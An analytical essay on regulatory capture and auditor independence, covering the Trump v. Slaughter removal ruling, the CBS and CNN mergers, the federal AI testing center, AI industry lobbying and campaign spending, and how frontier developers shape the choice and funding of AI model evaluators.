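### When there is no second reading to take

Some auditors' work is easier to check than others'. In Gujarat, a college could measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later and learn roughly what the auditor should have reported. Someone re-examining Enron's accounts would have had to judge whether a new kind of transaction followed rules written before anyone had thought of it. A AAA rating is even harder to check because it is a claim about probability, which one default does not disprove. The findings of evaluators whom AI companies pay to test their models are similarly difficult to check.

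Random assignment and central payment carry over best because they do not require anyone to know the right answer. They remove the auditor's reason to please the client, but on their own they also remove much of the reason to work hard, since the fee is guaranteed. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments might have to last several years. Random assignment also requires enough qualified outsiders. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few engineers outside Boeing could have examined MCAS without the company's help.

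Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. A regulator could commission a second audit and reward auditors whose conclusions matched, but auditors would then try to guess what a colleague would say, and anyone with an unusual finding would risk losing the reward even if the finding was right. Basing pay on how well judgments hold up years later, as a ranking of rating agencies would in effect do, avoids that problem but comes too late to stop a bubble. Auditors who face heavy penalties for missing a problem, and none for a false alarm, may also start to object to everything.

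Regulators can still check whether auditors did the work. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat probably came from auditors who never took the measurement. In finance, an inspector can find out whether an auditor looked at the contracts, even if experts disagree about how to account for them. Rahman (2012) describes another check in a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite. The person paying for the inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this by planting known errors in a set of accounts. Auditors who missed them would have no excuse, though those who found them would not necessarily be good at judging a novel transaction.

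A regulator must also be willing to act on truthful reports. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Who assigns the auditors matters just as much. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned them by lottery and raised the money themselves. In a permanent system, a public body would probably handle both assignment and funding, and a government that controlled that body could send lenient auditors to its friends and strict ones to its opponents. When companies pay their own auditors, the choice of auditor is at least spread across thousands of separate companies, whereas anyone who captured a central pool without a genuine lottery would control all the auditors.

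## The United States since 2025: presidential control of regulators and pressure on broadcasters

For more than a century, the US Congress limited the grounds on which presidents could dismiss regulators, to keep presidents from controlling them. Lawyers call such a limit removal protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had a typical version. A president could dismiss any of its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled this limit unconstitutional.

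By then President Donald Trump had dismissed dozens of officials covered by such rules. Officials who answer to him also decide whether companies that own news channels may merge, and run the federal bodies that test and investigate AI systems.

### Why Congress protected commissioners

Congress gave removal protection mainly to agencies run by a board. FTC commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, so a new president inherits some commissioners chosen by a predecessor, and no party may hold more than three of the five seats. Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, argued that independence lets such boards decide "on the merits, about the facts", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

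Members from the other party are also a source of information, because they see the same files as the chair and can publish a dissent if the majority drops a strong case.

The Constitution has no clause on how a president may dismiss officials, so the courts had to settle the question. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it ruled unanimously that Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy differences. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly judicial and partly legislative, so its members did not exercise the president's power.

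The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how the court then undermined that reasoning over decades. In 2010 the court refused to extend the exception to the audit oversight board that Congress created after Enron's collapse. It later did the same for the consumer finance regulator, which has a single director.

### Trump v. Slaughter

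When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He appointed a new chair, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March he dismissed the remaining Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of neglect or misconduct. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the reason given in their dismissal letters was that their continued service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities".

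Slaughter sued and won in the district court, and the appeals court refused to suspend the order reinstating her. The Supreme Court suspended it and later ruled against her, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. He argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who has to act through subordinates and must therefore be able to dismiss them. He held that the FTC does executive work when it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them.

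Roberts also argued that the president's power to remove commissioners makes them answerable to voters, who can remove a president but not a commissioner. He wrote that officials can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president has that power. He added that protected agencies don't escape politics, because they often become more subservient to Congress.

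This argument has some force against capture by an industry. A president who campaigned against a captured agency could do little about it if its commissioners had secure terms, just as Hungary's new government could not wait nine years for Orbán's appointees to leave. The argument works less well when it is the president who captures the agency. Voters can punish a president only for what they find out, and regulators are among the people who might tell them. A president who dismisses a commissioner to protect an ally also removes someone who could have exposed the favour.

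Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the court's two other liberals, replied that the framers never debated removal at the Constitutional Convention and that early Americans disagreed about it. Congress had created independent commissions since 1887, when it set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. She thought the history was too unsettled to justify telling Congress that the Constitution forbids such commissions. In her view, the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

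Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given agencies like the FTC broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps only because it expected the agencies to be independent, and the president now controls those powers too. Congress would have to pass a new law to take them back. Gorsuch expected a president to veto it, and overriding the veto would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

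### The exception for the central bank

The court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining. In *Trump v. Cook*, which the court also decided on 29 June, five justices let her stay while her lawsuit continued. They held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond, and that the Federal Reserve belongs to a separate tradition of central banking protected from politics.

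The ruling is provisional. Trump could try again after giving Cook notice and a hearing, and a lower court still has to decide whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause. DLA Piper quotes the majority's test, which asks whether the stated cause makes an official unfit or is a pretext for getting a "more congenial" replacement. That test describes the purpose of removal protection well. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only officials who influence monetary policy should have this protection. The majority there gave a historical answer, but another difference is that financial markets react quickly to political interference with interest rates, whereas nobody outside the FTC would immediately lose money if it quietly closed a case.

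*Slaughter* decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. It suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before an agency may act. Such rules would make it harder for a president to use an agency against opponents, but a president who wanted an agency to do nothing could still stop it by dismissing enough members.

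### The inspectors general

Inspectors general look for fraud and waste inside federal departments. On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, Trump dismissed 17 of them, including the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, each received the same two-sentence email giving "changing priorities" as the reason. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025).

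Inspectors general had weaker protection than FTC commissioners. The law did not restrict a president's grounds for dismissing them, but it required 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons. The notice period gave members of Congress time to ask what an inspector had been investigating, but Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving notice.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued in February 2025. In September Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could have given the required notice and dismissed them a month later, and that being kept from work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She postponed their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's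 *Storch v. Hegseth* still lists the case as ongoing.

Reyes measured the harm to the inspectors, who lost a month of work, but the notice rule mainly protected Congress and the public, who never got the reasons for the firings. A president has little reason to obey the rule if the only penalty is back pay funded by taxpayers.

### The sale of CBS

American broadcasters need licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). When a company that owns stations changes hands, the FCC can approve the transfer of its licences only if it finds that the transfer would serve the public interest. The law that sets this test also forbids the FCC to censor programmes, but the test is vague, and a merger can fail during a long review. The law has never explicitly protected FCC commissioners from removal by the president. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, a Trump appointee, told the Senate in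 December 2025 that the FCC was not an independent agency.

Trump sued CBS in October 2024, claiming that its programme *60 Minutes* had deceptively edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in that year's election. CBS's parent company, Paramount, called the suit meritless. Paramount was trying to complete an $8 billion merger with Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison, whose father, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, is close to Trump. In November 2024 Carr said on television that a complaint about the *60 Minutes* broadcast would probably come up when the FCC reviewed the merger.

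In April 2025 the programme's executive producer, Bill Owens, resigned, saying he could no longer run it independently. In early July Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million, most of it for his future presidential library, but did not apologise. On 24 July the FCC approved the merger two to one. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias, offer a range of political viewpoints and have no diversity programmes. Carr said Americans no longer trusted the national news media and welcomed Skydance's commitment to change CBS. Anna Gomez, the Democrat who voted against approval, objected to government control over newsroom decisions.

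These events and promises are on record, but the claim that Paramount paid Trump to get the merger approved is an inference. Paramount said the lawsuit was completely separate from the merger, and Carr also denied a connection. Companies sometimes settle weak lawsuits to avoid the cost of a trial.

No explicit bargain was necessary, however. If the merger was worth $1 billion to Paramount's shareholders (an invented figure), paying $16 million would have been worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of approval by more than 1.6 percentage points. The executives had heard Carr's interview and could make this calculation themselves. In Besley and Prat's terms, a merger approval is a cheap favour, because the government spends nothing on it and it can be worth a great deal to an owner. The promises are also hard to challenge in court, since Skydance offered them and had no reason to appeal.

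### What a new owner changes

Skydance appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute, as ombudsman. In October 2025 the company bought *The Free Press*, an online publication critical of mainstream journalism, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News.

That December, Weiss withdrew a *60 Minutes* report a few hours before it was due to air. The report was about men whom the Trump administration had deported to a prison in El Salvador. Weiss said it needed more reporting, including a fuller response from the administration. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues that the decision was political, and that if officials' silence was a reason to hold a story, they could block any story by declining to be interviewed. CBS broadcast the report in January 2026 with some additions. An editor might delay a story for the reasons Weiss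 gave, and the eventual broadcast counts against the idea that she meant to suppress it. But if CBS holds stories because officials won't comment, officials still have an incentive to refuse interviews about stories they want blocked.

A single dispute can't show whether a network's coverage has changed. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) measured changes in coverage at local stations bought in 2017 by Sinclair, a large broadcaster with conservative owners. They used transcripts from more than 700 stations to compare the newly bought stations with others in the same towns, before and after the sale. This comparison removes the effect of big national stories, which every station covers.

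After the purchase, Sinclair's new stations increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics. Their language also moved to the right, as measured by its similarity to phrases used by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Viewership fell slightly, so the owner's preferences explain the changes better than viewer demand does. The study covered only a few months and a small number of purchased stations, and a national network may behave differently.

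Nobody in government told Sinclair to change those stations. So a rightward shift at CBS would not show that Trump had ordered it, because new owners with conservative views might have made the same changes on their own. This can help a government that is trying to capture a broadcaster. If it can choose which buyers get approval, it does not need to give editors instructions, and the buyer can truthfully deny receiving any.

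### Paramount buys CNN

Paramount next agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned HBO and the cable news channel CNN. Cable channels need no broadcasting licence, so the Justice Department's competition lawyers had the main federal decision on the deal. In December 2025, while companies were still bidding for Warner, Trump said he would be involved in the decision and that CNN should have new owners. The department approved the $111 billion deal on 12 June 2026, as Folkenflik and Bowman report in *Justice Dept. approves Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026).

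The merger closed on 6 October, after 12 state attorneys general and the Writers Guild of America settled their objections, according to Yadav in *Skydance faces another antitrust lawsuit over Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery merger*. The combined company is now called Skydance. Consumers have filed a revised lawsuit asking a federal court in California to undo the merger or order the sale of assets including CNN. They argue that the merger could raise streaming prices and weaken competition in national television news.

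So far the two newsrooms remain separate. Weiss still runs CBS News, and Mark Thompson, who led CNN before the merger, has kept his job. Thompson said he was confident that the new owners would support independent news, while Scott Pelley, a former CBS anchor, warned CNN's staff about possible editorial changes. Ellison did not rule out eventually merging the two organisations when asked, according to CinemaBlend's *I’ve Wondered If Bari Weiss’ CBS News Will Merge With CNN*.

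Trump's remarks about CNN are on record, but they do not prove that he influenced the Justice Department. Its lawyers could have approved the deal on ordinary grounds, since viewers can still choose among ABC, NBC, Fox and many online sources. The merger also gives its owner far less control over television than Berlusconi had in Italy. But with the merger, a government seeking favourable coverage from both CBS and CNN has one owner to persuade instead of two, and that owner will probably need further government approvals.

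### The center that tests AI models

The main federal body for testing AI models began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at Trump's direction, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to NIST (2025). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

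NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. Its listed tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency that both tests an industry's products and promotes that industry's interests abroad may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

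CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Bennet reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had asked in August why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. Two former officials said anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think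 being closer to Trump could bring it more money and attention.

Publication does not seem to have stopped completely, since NIST has announced a new CAISI document on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. General guidance like this is less sensitive than a finding about a particular company's model. Nobody has shown that the White House suppressed a finding. CAISI's very small budget and the loss of two directors in four months could also explain the lack of reports.

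### The FTC's AI inquiry and the Super Intelligence Force

Unlike CAISI, the FTC can force companies to hand over documents. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible risks from their products. About two weeks later it sent both companies formal demands for information about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC also planned to send demands to other organisations.

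On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has almost the same name as the voluntary White House accord on AI safety that six companies signed five days before the announcement.

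FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also belongs to the force, so he is investigating two leading AI companies while serving on a body meant to keep the American industry ahead. Trump could dismiss him at any time without giving a reason. The inquiry began before the force existed, and a regulator can learn useful things by sitting with other officials. But if the FTC dropped the case, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had found too little evidence or the White House had lost interest, because the two Democrats who might have explained the decision in a dissent are no longer on the commission. A president could also use such an inquiry to pressure a company he disliked.

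On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before bringing charges in AI cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Large departments often coordinate cases this way to prevent conflicting decisions. The arrangement could also give the White House early warning of a prosecution, although the rules as described do not give the Super Intelligence Force a veto.

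| Body | What it can do | Protection from dismissal or redirection |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Test models with developers' consent | Very little: the Commerce Secretary reorganised it at the president's direction, and the administration dismissed a director within days |
| FTC | Demand documents, make rules and sue | None for commissioners since *Slaughter*, but only Congress can change its legal powers |
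| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate policy and write a report | None: the president created it and chose its members |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions | None: the department created it by memorandum |

Ordinary staff at these bodies have civil-service protection against arbitrary dismissal, but that protection is less certain after *Slaughter*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that the court did not expressly exempt the civil service, according to the ABA Journal. Other precedents still protect many federal workers, so courts will have to decide how broadly the ruling applies.

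State officials are harder for a president to control because he cannot dismiss them. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly violating consumer protection laws, a day before the FTC's demands became public. They could continue that case if the FTC abandoned its own. But state officials have their own political interests, and they can settle, as 12 of them did over the Warner merger.

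## How AI companies influence the rules and officials that govern them

AI companies are trying to influence the legislatures that write the laws state attorneys general enforce against them. The companies lobby, supply officials with information, hire former officials and pay for election campaigns. Much of this activity is on the public record, but its effect on the rules is much harder to establish. Critics also disagree about whether capture would make AI laws too strict or too weak.

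### The channels that experts named

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other policy experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). They asked each expert what AI companies wanted from policy and which methods of influence on a prepared list mattered most.

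Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none at all. Their examples included an exemption for particular companies and a law that moves duties from the developers of a model to the businesses that use it. They said less about lax enforcement, probably because the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, industry influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Companies can set the agenda, for example, by telling officials that regulation would let China win an AI race, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that legislators may later use as a template. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical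 details, and compared this to debating a military strategy with generals who have all the statistics.

Interviews like these can show which methods informed people take seriously, but not how often companies use those methods or whether they work. An expert who sees a company's proposal become law doesn't know what officials would have done without it. The prepared list may also have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their work that they had.

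### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), searched 100 news articles for signs of capture, using their own list of 27 patterns that range from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring conferences. They found 249 instances. Attempts to influence public debate, for example by hyping a product or playing down its risks, were the most common. The second most common was evasion of existing law, where companies ignored privacy, copyright, competition or labour laws, or interpreted them in contentious ways. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

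They drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that their own experts had collected, and took the other 75 from Reuters reports published around three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They searched Google News for the Reuters reports, filtered the headlines for words such as "openai" and "antitrust", removed irrelevant reports and sampled from the rest.

The results depended heavily on this choice. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Companies presumably lobbied just as much in both cases. Reporters rarely see private meetings with officials, whereas a copyright lawsuit is public once someone files it. A count of news stories would therefore make lawbreaking look more common than lobbying even if companies lobbied every day.

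The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed in part on 44 and had no pattern in common on 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a list of patterns, but a second team could easily arrive at different totals.

Some of the patterns would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks copyright law to train a model may deserve a penalty, but it has not turned the regulator away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these patterns change regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than a count of articles can support.

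### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants one light set of national rules instead of differing state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and supports states that pass their own. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Anthropic is its largest known donor.

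The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The total spending and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's lower count of spending, which is based on federal filings.

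| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending in federal filings to 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million, for all groups favouring stricter rules |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

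Both companies stress that they are independent of these networks, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic gave money directly to Public First, so its independence can mean at most that it does not control how the group spends that money. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive the group. Public First has also received millions from undisclosed sources, and Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

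Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its power, because it mostly supported candidates who were already likely to win. Most of the riskier candidates it supported lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Supporting a safe candidate can still be worthwhile for a donor who wants a grateful legislator, but gratitude is hard to measure, and the new Congress hasn't voted on anything yet.

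The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then ran for Congress. The network spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and a committee that Anthropic funded spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39 percent to 35 and blamed AI "oligarchs" for the result. The spending against him may have decided such a close race, but his side had nearly twice as much AI money. Shortly before the vote, KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have made him better known.

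A campaign like this can influence legislators it never targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told *Wired* that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. If ten other legislators abandoned strict bills after watching Bores lose, the network would have spent $800,000 for each of them, and no payment to any of them would appear in the records.

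November's election results probably made that threat less frightening. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of California's and Colorado's AI laws, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. When one network threatens legislators, they can now ask the other for money. But AI money supports both networks, and both promote AI in general. Someone who wants fewer data centres, or slower automation of office work, can't count on either.

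Voters' dislike of the industry also limits what its money can buy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign", and reports that several Democrats won by running against data centres. This dislike may be why many of the networks' advertisements never mention AI. One advertisement promoted a Texas candidate as a "stalwart Trump conservative" and mentioned competing with China.

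Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined total. He was not campaigning mainly on AI rules, so his spending is poor evidence that he was trying to influence them. Still, a politician whose campaign relied on money from an AI company's owner may hesitate to regulate that company.

### Officials who change jobs

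A company can also influence officials by hiring them. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. An interviewee mentioned this case to Wei and colleagues, but the hire may have had nothing to do with the invitations, since Microsoft was an obvious company to invite.

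Birhane and colleagues found ten reports of prominent people moving between government and the industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, two in the United States and two in Britain, the officials still owned a stake in a company while in office. Owning a stake gives an official an immediate reason to favour the company, even without the prospect of a future job there.

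AI companies can influence a congressional office without hiring anyone from it, for example by helping to fund technical staff, as some have done. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise in an office sometimes makes the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. A technical staffer who has this effect may be protecting a sponsor, recognising that a proposal is unworkable, or both.

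The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Several expected it to matter more once AI laws were in force, because the people who wrote the first rules would know how to interpret them and whom to call. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the prospect of an industry job can make an official lenient long before she leaves government. Testing whether this happens in AI policy would require comparing decisions by officials who later joined AI companies with decisions by those who didn't, which neither study includes. A ban on such moves would make it harder for governments to recruit people who understand the technology, since many of them have worked in the industry.

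### What companies asked of the European Union

Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI start-up. He lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. An interviewee at a European think tank said companies tried to weaken the act by seeking a broad exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download, and a higher threshold of computing power before a model counted as advanced.

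Companies got part of what they wanted. The act that the EU adopted in 2024 exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. Mistral's position also shows that treating "the industry" as a single captor is imprecise, because companies' interests differ. An exemption for open-source models helps Mistral compete with larger American companies that keep their models closed.

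The argument then moved to the code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the act. Companies helped draft it. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. They cite a 2025 commentary for this and do not compare the changes with what companies requested, so they give better evidence that the code was weakened than of why.

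In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a package known as the omnibus. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the European Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the act before all of it applied. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the final text postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

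The delay helped companies that wanted lighter rules, although the new bans added duties. A delay can also help companies that intend to comply but need more time. The case for capture would be stronger if critics could show that the Commission had planned to keep the original dates and changed its mind after companies objected. It would be stronger still if companies used the extra time to seek repeal.

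### Too much regulation or too little

In debates about AI, "regulatory capture" usually means Stigler's version, in which established companies support strict rules to keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to this danger, because they depend on dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because the leading developers could gain a great deal of influence over it, even without corruption. It adds that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies could also try to capture the regulator, because they may see AI as a threat to their incomes.

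Others think warnings about AI can serve the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers, whereas cigarette makers tried to prevent regulation by asking for more research. If this is a strategy, it carries a serious risk for AI companies, since 52 percent of registered voters in a 2026 CNBC survey wanted them to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed relevant rules.

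Whether a safety rule protects large companies from competition depends on who has to follow it. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model would barely notice, but a start-up with a budget of $10 million would lose half of it. A rule that covers both would protect the large company, while one that covers only billion-dollar models would not burden the start-up. Only three of the 17 interviews in 2024 touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training already cost a billion dollars.

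In 2026, OpenAI's president and investors paid for a campaign against strict AI rules, which doesn't fit a simple version of the theory that such rules mainly protect the leading developers. Anthropic's support for stricter rules is harder to interpret, because its public position would be the same whether it believed the rules were necessary or stood to gain from them. A company that already has costly safeguards benefits when the law makes its competitors pay for the same ones.

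An accusation of capture can also be a lobbying tactic. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses its title to describe companies warning of capture in order to prevent regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings, citing statements by Andreessen Horowitz among others. The firm's founders have since become leading donors to the campaign for light regulation. A self-interested warning can still be correct, so someone has to check it against the details of each bill.

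Regulators need the industry's help because developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily discover. Officials who refused to talk to developers would write worse rules, and might require tests that don't work. Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential. But companies can choose what to share. The researchers' interviewees complained that companies publicised flattering uses of AI while withholding details of training data and, in OpenAI's case, of its GPT-4 model.

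Companies might overwhelm officials with technical material in written comments on AI policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law.

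Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture the information regulators rely on through public comments alone. This is reassuring about the written record, but a company can describe its own model without citing a journal article, and what it tells an official at a private dinner never enters the record. Citation counts also don't measure influence. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

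### New York's RAISE Act as a test case

New York's law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Critics could make two opposite charges against it. For either charge to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, they would have to show that the industry caused a shift away from the public interest.

Critics could charge that leading developers obtained the law to shut out rivals. The law also has a public-interest justification, because officials who hear about incidents early can prevent worse ones. That justification would fail if, for example, the reports contained nothing useful to officials or the paperwork drove small developers out of business. There is no evidence of either yet, because the act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. The charge also does not explain how developers obtained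 the law. Anthropic supports state laws like this one, but the $15 million for Bores's campaign cannot explain why he sponsored the bill, because it came afterward. The money could encourage other legislators to write similar bills.

A critic could make the opposite charge, that companies weakened the law before it was final. To prove this, the critic would need successive drafts, the changes that companies requested, and some evidence that legislators or the governor made those changes because companies asked. Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores don't prove this, since they came after he had sponsored the bill.

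Leading the Future wants national rules in place of differing state ones, and a single standard could serve the public well if it also required companies to report incidents. If Congress cancelled New York's incident-reporting requirement without replacing it, critics could much more easily show a move away from the public interest. They would still have to prove that the industry caused it, but they would have two years of campaign records to start from.

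## Who chooses, pays and limits the evaluators of AI models

New York's RAISE Act relies on AI companies to report their own safety incidents, and officials may need outside experts, such as evaluators, to tell whether a report is complete. Evaluators test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and some also examine the company's safeguards. Most of the evidence they need belongs to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers can therefore influence an evaluation at every stage, from inviting the evaluator to responding to a bad finding.

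### From the invitation to the report

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only the developer can show an evaluator an unreleased model or the records of its training. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer agrees to one or commissions and pays for it. In both cases the developer can pass over an evaluator it expects to be difficult. Anthropic, for example, chose the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator embedded in the company.

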